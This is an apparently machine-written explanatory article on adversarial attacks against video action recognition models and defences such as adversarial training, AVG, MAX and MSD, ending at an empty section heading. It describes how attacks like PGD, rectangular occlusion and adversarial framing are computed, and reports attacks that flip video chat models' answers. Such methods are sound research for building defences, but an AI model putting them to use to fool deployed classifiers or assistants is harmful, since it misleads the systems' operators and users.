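# Defending video action recognition against several attack types, including physical attacks

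## Video classifiers, adversarial inputs and adversarial training

Video action recognition is the task of naming what people do in a short clip, such as playing the violin or doing a high jump. Neural networks do this well on ordinary footage, but someone who knows how a network works can make it give the wrong label by changing a clip very slightly, or by changing one small part of it, in ways that mostly wouldn't fool a person. Researchers call an input altered on purpose in this way an adversarial example, and a method for producing one an attack. Attacks on video range from faint noise over every frame to an object placed in front of the camera, and a defence built for one kind often gives little protection against the others. There is still fairly little research on resisting several kinds at once, and most of its methods come from research on still images.

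### From a clip to a label

A network receives a video clip as a block of numbers. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, write it as a tensor (an array with several axes) X of size T × H × W × C, where T is the number of frames, H and W are the height and width of each frame in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels, normally red, green and blue. Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, sample 40 frames from each video and shrink them to 112 × 112 pixels. Each input therefore has 40 × 112 × 112 × 3, or about 1.5 million, numbers, and an attacker might alter any of them.

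The network turns this block into a score for each action class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Many networks accept only short clips. To label a whole video, Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017), in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?*, split it into successive 16-frame clips, average the clips' scores for each class and choose the class with the highest average.

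Their networks are 3D convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. In the 3D version, the grid covers time as well as height and width. It is typically 3 × 3 × 3, so each sum combines three neighbouring frames. Such a layer can respond to an edge that moves between frames, and deeper layers combine these responses over longer stretches of the clip. Lo and Patel set out to defend Hara and colleagues' 3D ResNeXt-101, a network about a hundred layers deep, as did Kinfu and Vidal.

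The video transformer in *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) cuts a clip into "tubelets", small blocks a few frames deep and some pixels across, and converts each block into a vector called a token. Self-attention then updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. The first layer can therefore relate the opening frame to the last one, whereas in a convolutional network that span grows layer by layer. Computation rises with the square of the number of tokens. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, cut into tubelets of 2 × 16 × 16, gives 3,136 tokens and nearly ten million pairs to compare, and doubling the frames quadruples the pairs. *ViViT* also presents versions that need less computation, some of which compare tokens within one time step before they compare across time.

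In both designs, the score for each class depends smoothly on the pixels of every frame, so an attacker can use calculus to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments on defences use two small collections of clips, HMDB-51 and UCF-101. The larger Kinetics-400 serves mainly for pretraining and for tests of newer models. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, give the sizes side by side:

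| Dataset | Year | Action classes | Clips | Source videos | Typical clip length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 2011 | 51 | 6,766 | 3,312 | about 3 seconds |
| UCF-101 | 2012 | 101 | 13,320 | 2,500 | about 7 seconds |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 400 | 306,245 | 306,245 | about 10 seconds |

UCF-101 is less varied than one would expect from its clip count. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) describes 27 hours of YouTube footage in which the clips of each action fall into 25 groups, and clips in the same group may share a background or performer. By contrast, every clip in Kinetics comes from a different video. Hara and colleagues found that even a shallow 18-layer 3D network overfits when trained on UCF-101 or HMDB-51 alone, so researchers usually pretrain on Kinetics and then fine-tune on the smaller dataset.

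Kinetics is distributed as a list of YouTube links, so two groups that report results on Kinetics-400 may not have used exactly the same clips. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kinetics-400 averaged 683 clips per class in October 2020. That is about 273,000 clips in total, some 33,000 fewer than at release, presumably because videos had gone offline.

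### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is an array of the same shape as the clip. The attacker adds it to X so that the network labels X + δ wrongly. Without some limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in another video altogether. The limit is the budget, and three measures of size are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the clip.
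- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, in other words ordinary Euclidean distance.
- The L0 norm is the count of entries that change at all, however large the change. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but everyone calls it one.)

These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. In a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 4/255 gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.016, an L2 norm of about 12 and an L0 norm of 602,112. Shifting a single value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 by all three measures. The uniform shift is far smaller by the first measure and far larger by the other two, so robustness within one budget implies little about robustness within another.

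An Lp-bounded attack limits the size of δ under such a norm. Lo and Patel use an L-infinity limit of 4/255, which makes the change hard to see. Other attacks can change colours almost freely, but only inside a rectangle, on a border around the frame, or at a fixed number of scattered pixels.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Kinfu and Vidal write its update as

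$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),\,y)\right)\right)$$

Here F is the network, θ its weights and y the correct label. The loss L rises as the network gives the correct label a smaller share of its score. Despite its name, the procedure changes the clip to increase this loss. The gradient ∇ contains the rate at which the loss would rise as each number in the clip increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each value moves, and the projection Π returns any value that has moved beyond the budget ε to the budget's limit.

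Suppose PGD perturbs a pixel whose red value is 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 4 and a step size of 3. The perturbation starts at 0. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, the perturbation becomes 3 and the red value 123. If the gradient is still positive, the next step would take the perturbation to 6, but the projection cuts it back to 4, so the red value is 124. Because the other pixels have also changed, the gradient at this pixel may then turn negative, in which case the perturbation falls to 1 and the red value to 121. PGD on video updates every pixel in every frame this way at the same time.

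A badly tuned step size weakens an attack and makes a model look safer than it is. Kinfu and Vidal measured the loss of a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101 over many settings and found that the attack was strongest only in a narrow band of step sizes near 0.2(ε + 1) on the 0-to-255 scale, where ε is the perturbation budget. Much smaller steps gave a very weak attack. Above 2ε the loss stopped changing, because a step that long moves any pixel value to one edge of the allowed range. With a tuned step size and ε = 4, the attack cut an undefended model's accuracy from 92.3% to 2.65%.

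### What the attacker knows

Computing the gradient for the update above requires the network's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't, and either queries the network many times and observes its outputs, or computes the perturbation on a substitute network and relies on it to transfer to the target. Lo and Patel used the second method for their black-box test, computing perturbations on a 3D Wide ResNet-50 trained only on clean videos and testing them on the 3D ResNeXt-101.

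In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only part of how the model works. Lo and Patel use the term for attacks where the attacker has the network's weights but doesn't know which of its parallel batch normalisation layers (which rescale the network's internal values) a clip will pass through.

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Suppose a system blurs each clip before classifying it. If an attacker computes gradients on the classifier alone, the blur may remove much of the perturbation. An adaptive attacker also computes gradients through the blur, and so looks for perturbations that survive it. If a defence has been tested only against non-adaptive attacks, its reported accuracy is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

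### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train on attacked clips. Kinfu and Vidal state the objective as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left(\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(F(X+\delta;\theta),\,y)\right)$$

E stands for the average over the training clips. The inner step holds the weights fixed while PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each clip. The outer step then holds those perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked clips. The two steps alternate throughout training because perturbations computed against earlier weights, even those from the previous batch, may no longer work against the current ones.

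Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with five steps, each weight update takes about six pairs of passes instead of one. On video, each pass also covers 16 or 40 frames instead of a single image. Training against a second attack type adds another inner search. Lo and Patel save some computation by starting from pretrained weights.

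Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unattacked videos. In Lo and Patel's experiments on UCF-101, PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from 3.3% to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on clean videos from 89.0% to 78.6%. Kinfu and Vidal saw a steeper fall in clean accuracy on the same dataset and architecture, from 92.3% to between 28.8% and 72.9%, depending on the budget and step size in training. At the budget that Lo and Patel used, Kinfu and Vidal's model reached 70.1% on clean videos and 40.5% under attack. The two papers used different training recipes, and Kinfu and Vidal also tuned their test attacks to be as strong as possible and called Lo and Patel's weak, so it is hard to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap between their results.

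The 28.8% is odd because it came from training with the step size that maximises the loss, which is the most faithful way to carry out the inner step. Halving that step size gave a model with 72.9% clean accuracy and 40.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4, compared with 20.5% under the same attack for the model trained with the full step. At least for this network, a stronger attack in training does not reliably produce a stronger model.

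### Pretrained models of 2025

Most of the figures so far come from convolutional networks of the late 2010s. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether large pretrained models are also vulnerable. Video foundation models are large encoders, pretrained on broad collections of data, that convert a clip into numerical features called embeddings. Developers download one and build their own system on top. Lu and colleagues assume the attacker has only the public encoder, does not know what the finished system does, has none of its training data and cannot query it.

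Because it has no label to attack, the method pushes the embeddings of the altered clip away from those of the original. One term of its loss measures the plain distance between the two sets of embeddings. Another contrasts each frame's embedding with those of other frames, both from clean to attacked and from attacked to clean. A third pushes the embeddings of neighbouring attacked frames apart to disrupt the clip's consistency over time. The method uses PGD-style updates with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

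The attack on THUMOS14, a benchmark for finding when each action in a long video starts and stops, used perturbations computed on the public VideoMAE-base encoder. ActionFormer, a detector that uses this encoder without further training, fell from a mean average precision of 50.40% to 0.12%. AdaTAD's developers had fine-tuned the encoder, but this changed it too little to protect the detector, which fell from 53.17% to 4.07% under the same attack and to 3.05% under the strongest variant.

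The same approach worked on chat models that answer questions about video. Starting from the SigLIP encoder, the attack flipped 76% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct action recognition answers. With the budget doubled to 16/255, it flipped 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Newer versions have since replaced both of these commercial models.

The first of these results is less surprising than "without task knowledge" suggests, because if a victim uses a public encoder unchanged, the attacker already has most of the victim's weights. That setting is closer to grey-box than to black-box. Attacks on the commercial models succeed less often, even with twice the budget. The victims are detectors and chat models rather than plain classifiers, but Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) found much the same weakness in classifiers in *VCR-Bench*, where VideoMAEv2's accuracy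 fell from 84% to an average of 29% across their attacks on 100 Kinetics-400 videos.

In practice, as Lo and Patel describe, a video classifier may receive a clean clip, one with a known attack, or one with an attack that nobody had thought of when the model was trained. Most clips are presumably clean, but the file doesn't indicate which kind it is, and the system has to label it correctly in each case. Defense would be manageable if every clip carried the one kind of perturbation that the model had been trained on.

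## The attack types and why training on one does not protect against another

Most digital attacks on video classifiers use the PGD update and differ mainly in which pixels the attacker may change and by how much. A mask m, an array of ones and zeros with the same shape as the clip, expresses the first of these limits. Multiplying each PGD step by the mask gives

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_i + \alpha\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),\,y)\right)\right)$$

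where ⊙ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. A pixel with a 1 in the mask moves as in ordinary PGD, and a pixel with a 0 keeps its original value. With ones everywhere, this is ordinary PGD on the full frame. Lo and Patel use this form for an attack on the border of the frame. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, describe printed eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs in much the same way, with a different mask for each.

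### Four masks

Full-frame PGD changes every pixel. It represents an attacker who can edit the video file or stream, because no ordinary object in a scene could change each pixel separately.

The rectangular occlusion attack (ROA) changes only one rectangle per frame, but almost without limit. Wu and colleagues designed it for still images, as a stand-in for stickers and other small objects that cover part of a scene. Their attacker slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then runs PGD inside the rectangle there. Lo and Patel skip the search to save computation and place the rectangle at random in each frame. This probably weakens the attack, and it also makes the rectangle less like a sticker, which would stay on its object from frame to frame. Kinfu and Vidal use much the same attack under the name masked PGD.

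Adversarial framing (AF) changes only the border of a video frame. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając et al., 2018) introduced the attack with a border added around the outside of the picture, so it covers none of the picture. The same border works on every frame of every video. The paper's example is an uploader who wants forbidden footage to pass a website's filter without distracting viewers. On UCF-101, a border one pixel wide lowered a 3D ResNeXt-101's accuracy from 85.95% to 65.77%, and one four pixels wide lowered it to 2.05%. A plain black border of four pixels lowered accuracy by less than two points, so the damage comes mainly from the pattern.

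Lo and Patel instead overwrite the outermost pixels of the video frame itself and compute a new border for each video, which makes the attack stronger. They class AF as physically realisable, though the upload example is a digital edit. To carry out the attack in front of a camera, an attacker would need something like a patterned frame around the whole view.

Lo and Patel introduced the salt-and-pepper attack (SPA), which changes a fixed number of scattered pixels in each frame. The idea comes from an earlier attack that changed a single pixel of an image, but SPA picks its pixels at random and runs PGD on them instead of searching for the best ones. The result looks like the black and white specks produced by a faulty sensor or a bad transmission. Like full-frame PGD, SPA requires access to the digital video.

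Each of Lo and Patel's frames is 112 × 112 pixels, or 12,544 pixels in total. Their rectangle is 30 × 30 pixels. Their border is 10 pixels wide and leaves an interior of 92 × 92 pixels, or 8,464 pixels, untouched.

| Attack | Pixels changed per frame | Share of the frame | Largest change to a colour value | Largest total change per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12,544 | 100% | 4/255 | 590 |
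| ROA | 900 | 7.2% | 255/255 | 2,700 |
| AF | 4,080 | 32.5% | 255/255 | 12,240 |
| SPA | 100 | 0.8% | 255/255 | 300 |

The last column adds up the largest allowed changes to all the colour values in a frame, on a scale from 0 to 1. For PGD, that is 12,544 × 3 × 4/255. These totals are upper limits, because a mid-grey value can move only half the scale before it reaches black or white. PGD changes about 125 times as many pixels as SPA, but its total is less than twice as large, and both totals are well below those for ROA and AF. The AF border covers four and a half times the area of the ROA rectangle.

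### Attacks on a few frames

A mask can also select frames and leave the rest of the video clean. Such an attack stands for someone who can edit the video but wants to touch as little of it as possible. (The flickering attack, which a lamp can produce, shifts the colour of whole frames over time.)

*Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) describes an attack on a classifier that works on optical flow, the estimated motion between neighbouring frames. The attack ranks frames by saliency, the average size of the gradient over a frame's pixels, then perturbs them one at a time, starting with the most salient, until the label changes. A stronger variant recomputes the gradients after every failed attempt. At the smallest budget tested, it lowered accuracy on 11-frame clips from UCF-101 from 74.0% to 3.8%, and its successful attacks changed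 2.9 frames on average. A single step on all 11 frames lowered accuracy only to 25.7%, so up-to-date gradients helped the attacker more than extra frames did. The attack probably also benefits from the fact that each frame, except the first and last, is used in two flow calculations, so altering one frame corrupts two estimates of motion.

*Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) uses a penalty instead of a ranking. The penalty is the L2,1 norm, which is the sum of the L2 norms of the perturbations in each frame. Minimising it tends to push the perturbation in whole frames to zero. A mask can also keep chosen frames clean. The attack targeted recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one frame to the next, so perturbing an early frame could change the network's output on later, unperturbed frames.

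On UCF-101, changing eight of 40 frames fooled the network on every test video. Changing four frames was enough for 91.8% of the videos, and changing one was enough for 59.7%. But changing fewer frames required stronger noise. The average perturbation was nearly 28 times as large in the one-frame attack as in the attack on all 40 frames.

The DeepSAVA attack in *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) does better with one frame, which an automated search selects. It adds noise to the frame and distorts it spatially, so that parts of the picture move slightly. The mask equation doesn't cover this distortion, and an Lp norm measures it poorly, since a tiny shift of a sharp edge changes many pixel values a lot. Mu and colleagues therefore measure the change with an index of structural similarity between the original and altered frames. The attack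 fooled I3D, a 3D convolutional network, on 99.5% to 100% of videos, a result that already appeared in an earlier paper, *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021).

### Multiplying instead of adding

All the masked attacks above add something to the pixel values. Lo and Patel (2020), in *MultAV*, multiply them instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon_m}\left(x^t \odot \alpha_m^{\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)}\right)$$

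Each step multiplies a value by α<sub>m</sub> if the gradient at that point is positive and divides the value by α<sub>m</sub> if the gradient is negative. The budget ε<sub>m</sub> limits how many times larger or smaller a value may become, whereas an L-infinity budget limits the difference.

With MultAV's bound of 1.04, a pixel value of 200 on the 0-to-255 scale can rise to 208 or fall to about 192. A value of 20 can change by less than 1, and a black pixel stays black. PGD with an additive budget of 4 can change either value by 4. MultAV can therefore change bright areas more than PGD can and dark areas less, with the crossover at a value of about 100, and its perturbations show the outlines of objects in the scene. Its real-world counterpart is speckle, a noise that multiplies the signal in radar and ultrasound images. Action recognition rarely uses either kind of image, so MultAV is mainly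 useful for testing whether a defence depends on the attack being additive.

The multiplicative rule works with any of the masks. Lo and Patel trained a smaller network, 3D ResNet-18, on UCF-101 against either the additive or the multiplicative version of each attack, then tested it on the multiplicative version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Multiplicative attack in the test | No defence | Trained on the additive version | Trained on the multiplicative version |
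|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7.19 | 41.61 | 47.00 |
| L2 | 2.67 | 9.94 | 16.23 |
| ROA | 2.30 | 42.45 | 44.12 |
| AF | 0.26 | 51.23 | 66.35 |
| SPA | 4.02 | 54.74 | 55.54 |

The gap between the last two columns is consistent and reaches 15 points on AF, and Lo and Patel call it serious. But training on the additive version still provides most of the protection. It gives nearly all of the improvement that training on the multiplicative attack gives on ROA and SPA, about 86% of it on L-infinity, and about 77% on AF. On L2 it gives only about half, and neither model is robust there. Lo and Patel tested transfer only from additive training to multiplicative attacks.

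### Training on one attack at a time

Changing the mask does far more harm. Lo and Patel adversarially trained 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF-101 against each of the four masked attacks separately and tested every model against all four. Each attack was white-box and used five PGD steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column is union accuracy, the share of videos that a model labels correctly both without an attack and under every attack.

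| Trained on | Clean | PGD | ROA | AF | SPA | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 89.0 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 78.6 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 67.1 | 0.3 |
| ROA | 82.6 | 12.5 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| AF | 84.6 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 2.1 |
| SPA | 83.5 | 36.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 69.5 | 0.2 |

The model trained on a given attack is the most accurate against it, but accuracy is usually much lower against the other attacks. The PGD model labels almost half the videos correctly under PGD, but only 5.0% under ROA. Under AF it labels 0.6% correctly, which is worse than the undefended model and about what guessing among 101 classes would give. The ROA model does well against ROA's rectangles but labels only 12.5% of videos correctly under PGD. An attacker who can choose among the four attacks can make each of these models mislabel more than 90% of videos.

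Kinfu and Vidal object that these attacks are weak. A better-tuned attack could lower the 49.0% or the 69.0%, so these figures are upper limits on the true robustness. The low numbers are still evidence of failure, because an attack that already succeeds with five steps would hardly do worse with more steps or better tuning.

Wu and colleagues had earlier found similar failures on still images. They trained a traffic sign classifier with PGD, raising the budget in stages, and then simulated stickers on 40 stop signs. Under the strongest version of the attack, the undefended model recognised 25% of the signs, the best PGD-trained model 42.5%, and a model trained on ROA 90.5%. Small differences mean little with so few signs, but the 48-point gap between the PGD and ROA models is large.

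On face recognition, PGD training actually made one attack more effective. With an adversarial patch over 5% of the picture, the undefended model kept 80.7% accuracy, while the PGD-trained models fell to between 21.8% and 57.4%. (On traffic signs, most of the PGD-trained models did slightly better than the undefended one under a patch of the same size.)

Wu and colleagues' evidence suggests that PGD training protects weakly against stickers and eyeglass frames because they differ too much from Lp-bounded attacks, not because Lp-bounded attacks are too hard to train against. The training did protect against perturbations like those it used. The face recognition model trained with a final budget of 16/255 kept 83.8% accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, while the undefended model kept 1.7%.

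### Do the attacks fall into two groups?

Lo and Patel divide the four attacks into an Lp-bounded group (PGD and SPA) and a physically realisable group (ROA and AF). They assume that perturbations within a group have similar statistical distributions, so training on one attack should also protect against the other in its group. If that were right, a defender would need to train on only one attack from each group.

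Raw accuracy is an awkward measure of this, because some attacks are harder to resist than others even for a model that trained on them. A fairer one is the share of the possible gain. Training on ROA raises accuracy under AF from 1.6% to 54.0%, a gain of 52.4 points. Training on AF itself gains 78.9 points. ROA training therefore provides 66% of the protection that AF training does. The same calculation on the rest of the matrix gives:

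| Trained on | Against PGD | Against ROA | Against AF | Against SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 7% | −1% | 96% |
| ROA | 20% | 100% | 66% | 15% |
| AF | 8% | 5% | 100% | 6% |
| SPA | 74% | 3% | −1% | 100% |

The hypothesis holds well for PGD and SPA in both directions. Training on faint changes everywhere protects against extreme changes to a hundred pixels, which is a little surprising, but the total change may partly explain it. If a network's score responds to many pixels across the frame, each with a modest weight, the damage depends roughly on the sum of all the changes, and the maximum sums are fairly close, at 590 for PGD and 300 for SPA. Both attacks also spread their changes over the whole frame, so neither hides one region completely.

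In the other group, ROA training gives two thirds of the possible protection against AF, but AF training gives only 5% of the possible protection against ROA, with an accuracy of 3.9%. That is less protection than ROA training gives against PGD, which is in a different group. Lo and Patel correctly note that the PGD and ROA models generalise within their groups, but the AF model is a counterexample to the general claim that training on one attack protects against others in its group.

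The position of the masks probably explains why AF training gives almost no protection against a rectangle in the interior. The AF border always covers the same pixels, so training can make the network insensitive to the outermost 10 pixels without changing how it uses the interior. The AF model keeps 80.5% accuracy under the AF attack, only about four points below its clean accuracy, as one would expect if the network had mostly stopped using the border.

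ROA training has no such shortcut, because the rectangle can appear anywhere. If all positions are equally likely, about 42% of the rectangles overlap the border region, so ROA training also covers the pixels that AF changes, while AF training never changes the central 8,464 pixels. Training on a border-shaped mask that moves around the frame would directly test whether AF's fixed position is the reason AF training doesn't protect against rectangles. If the resulting model still didn't resist them, the shape or size of the mask would matter more.

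The still-image results also suggest that training on rectangles helps protect a model against other shapes. Wu and colleagues' ROA-trained models resisted eyeglass frames and groups of small stickers much better than PGD-trained models did. But the protection weakened as patches grew. A face recognition model trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the picture kept 97.2% accuracy under a patch covering 15%, 81.2% at 20%, and only 24.2% at 25%.

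### Choosing the training attacks

A label such as "physically realisable" is therefore a poor guide to which attack in a group to train on. A defender has to measure how well training on each attack protects against the others in its group. ROA is the better choice of the two physically realisable attacks, even though AF changes a larger area and AF training lowers clean accuracy less. The choice between the two Lp-bounded attacks, PGD and SPA, is closer. PGD training protects better against SPA than SPA training does against PGD, but it lowers clean accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.5 for SPA training.

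Suppose a defender trained a separate model on each of two attacks and could always send a clip to the better model. According to the matrix, the models trained on PGD and ROA would together reach at least 49.0% accuracy under each of the four attacks, and those trained on SPA and ROA at least 36.9%. With any of the other four pairs, accuracy would be 12.5% or lower under at least one attack. AF and SPA also come from different groups, but accuracy under ROA would be 3.9% with that pair.

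Lo and Patel use PGD and ROA as the known attacks in their later experiments and keep AF and SPA as the unforeseen ones, which is the most favourable of the six possible choices. Good results on AF and SPA are evidence about attacks that closely resemble the training attacks, but much weaker evidence about an attack with a very different mask. The matrix contains no attack on a few selected frames and none that distorts the picture spatially. It covers one network and one dataset, with a single budget per attack.

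The calculation for pairs also assumes two separate models and a perfect choice between them. A single network trained on both attacks has to resist both with one set of weights, and changes to those weights that help against one attack may hurt against the other.

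## Training on several attack types at once

A network trained on two attack types needs features that still predict the label under both, and there may be few of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) constructs an artificial task with no such features. Every input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each weak feature is noise whose average is shifted towards the label by a small amount η. The sum of the weak features predicts the label well, although each one is nearly useless alone.

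The first attack can shift every feature by 2η. This hardly affects the strong feature but moves the average of every weak feature to the wrong side, so the attack defeats a classifier that relies on the weak features. The second attack has an L1 budget of 2, which limits the sum of all the absolute changes. That is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, which defeats a classifier that relies on it, but it barely changes the sum of the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task does better than guessing when its error is averaged over the two attacks.

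Video is far more complex than this case, so the impossibility result need not carry over. Still, the two attacks resemble PGD and ROA, so a network trained on both may well do worse against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone.

### Summing the losses or taking the worst

Let S<sub>i</sub> be the set of perturbations that attack type i allows, and N the number of attack types in training. Tramèr and Boneh propose two joint objectives. The first, AVG, adds up the losses of all the types:

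$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\delta_i\in S_i} L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),\,y)\right]$$

(They divide the sum by N, which only changes its scale.) The second, MAX, keeps only the type with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta_i\in S_i} L(F(X+\delta_i;\theta),\,y)\right]$$

Suppose a clip has a loss of 1 under PGD and 3 under ROA. AVG adjusts the weights to lower the total of 4, while MAX adjusts them to lower only the ROA loss of 3. MAX therefore trains the model against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each clip, and union accuracy measures robustness to that same attacker.

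AVG and MAX both require a full attack of every type on every batch. With two types and five PGD steps each, the search takes ten forward-backward passes. AVG then trains on both attacked versions, for 12 passes in total. MAX trains on one, for 11 passes plus the forward passes needed to compare the losses. Training on one attack type takes six forward-backward passes. Tramèr and Boneh note that the computation grows linearly with the number of types.

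They tested the objectives on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with L-infinity and L1 attacks. Separate models reached 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity and 66.2% against L1, so a single model that matched them could reach at most 66.2% against both attacks together. MAX reached 61.1% and AVG 59.4%. Both models had 100% accuracy in training, which suggests that they partly memorised the training images because they could not learn enough features that resist both attacks.

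On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, joint training on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks failed in another way. The network learned filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a small L-infinity change can't reach the threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can change a pixel enough to pass it, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based attack has no information about which pixels to change. The network therefore looked robust during training, but attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to about 52%. This problem, called gradient masking, is especially harmful in joint training. If one inner attack misses effective perturbations, its loss is too low, and both AVG and MAX give it too little weight.

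### Choosing the worst direction at every step

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, object that in AVG and MAX each attack searches on its own, within its own budget. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation and reconsiders the attack type at every step:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{p}\left(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\right), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L(F(X+\delta_p^{(t+1)};\theta),\,y)$$

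Here p runs over the norms, v<sub>p</sub> is the step that raises the loss fastest for a given step length in norm p, and Π<sub>p</sub> projects the result back into that norm's budget. For L-infinity, v<sub>p</sub> moves every value by the same amount. For L2, it moves each value in proportion to its gradient, and for L1, it moves only the few values with the largest gradients. At each step, MSD computes a candidate for each norm from the current perturbation, keeps the one with the highest loss and starts the next step from there.

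Each step of the search computes one gradient and uses it for every norm, so five steps with three norms need five backward passes, compared with 15 for AVG and MAX. Each candidate still needs its own forward pass. Maini and colleagues say the computational complexity is the same as for ordinary adversarial training, which is fair for the backward passes but doesn't count the extra forward passes.

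On still images, MSD withstood L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together better than MAX or AVG did. It kept 58.4% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for MAX and 34.9% for AVG, and 47.0% on CIFAR10, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. AVG and MAX were also hard to tune. In a search over training settings on MNIST, only 10% of the MAX settings gave more than 40% accuracy under all attacks, while about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%.

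### The joint objectives on video

Lo and Patel compared the three objectives on UCF-101 with 3D ResNeXt-101, training on PGD and ROA. They added a loss on clean videos to all three, so these are not quite the original methods. They also tested TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to lose less clean accuracy in adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[L(F(X;\theta),\,y) + \max_{\delta\in S} L(F(X+\delta;\theta),\,F(X;\theta))\right]$$

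The first term of the TRADES loss trains the network to label the clean clip correctly. The second trains it to give the attacked clip the same output as the clean one, regardless of the correct label. Lo and Patel combined TRADES with the AVG strategy to cover more than one attack type. The table shows percentage accuracy under white-box attacks.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | ROA | AF | SPA | Union |
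|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.3 | 29.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 42.2 | 1.9 |
| AVG | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| MAX | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 0.7 |

AVG has the highest union accuracy, more than twice the 7.9% from training on ROA alone. But it is 11 points less accurate under PGD and 18 points less accurate under ROA than the models trained on a single attack, which reached 49.0% and 69.0%. It also has lower clean accuracy than either of them.

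Accuracy drops even more under AF. Training on ROA alone gave 54.0% accuracy under AF without using any borders in training, but adding PGD reduced this to 18.5%. Joint training can therefore also weaken the protection that training on one attack type gives against an unforeseen one. The AVG model classifies 18.5% of videos correctly under AF and 17.3% correctly under every attack, so AF accounts for almost all of its union failures.

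AVG's lead is also fragile. On a different network, 3D Wide ResNet-50, AVG did better against both known attacks, with 43.1% accuracy under PGD and 55.6% under ROA, but its accuracy under AF fell to 3.5%, which lowered its union accuracy too. On HMDB-51, AVG had a union accuracy of 1.4%, and the other three methods had zero. The results for the known attacks alone would not have revealed these failures.

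MAX trailed AVG in all three video comparisons, although it targets the worst case directly. One possible reason is that AVG trains on two attacked versions of every clip and MAX on one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lo and Patel found the opposite order on CIFAR10 photographs with the same four attack types. MAX reached a union accuracy of 33.7% there, and AVG 28.1%. Maini and colleagues found AVG ahead on the same photographs with different attacks. The better method seems to depend on the data and the attacks, so it has to be found by trying both.

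In Lo and Patel's black-box test, AVG kept a union accuracy of 56.2% and MAX 57.9%.

### Why MSD fails against rectangles

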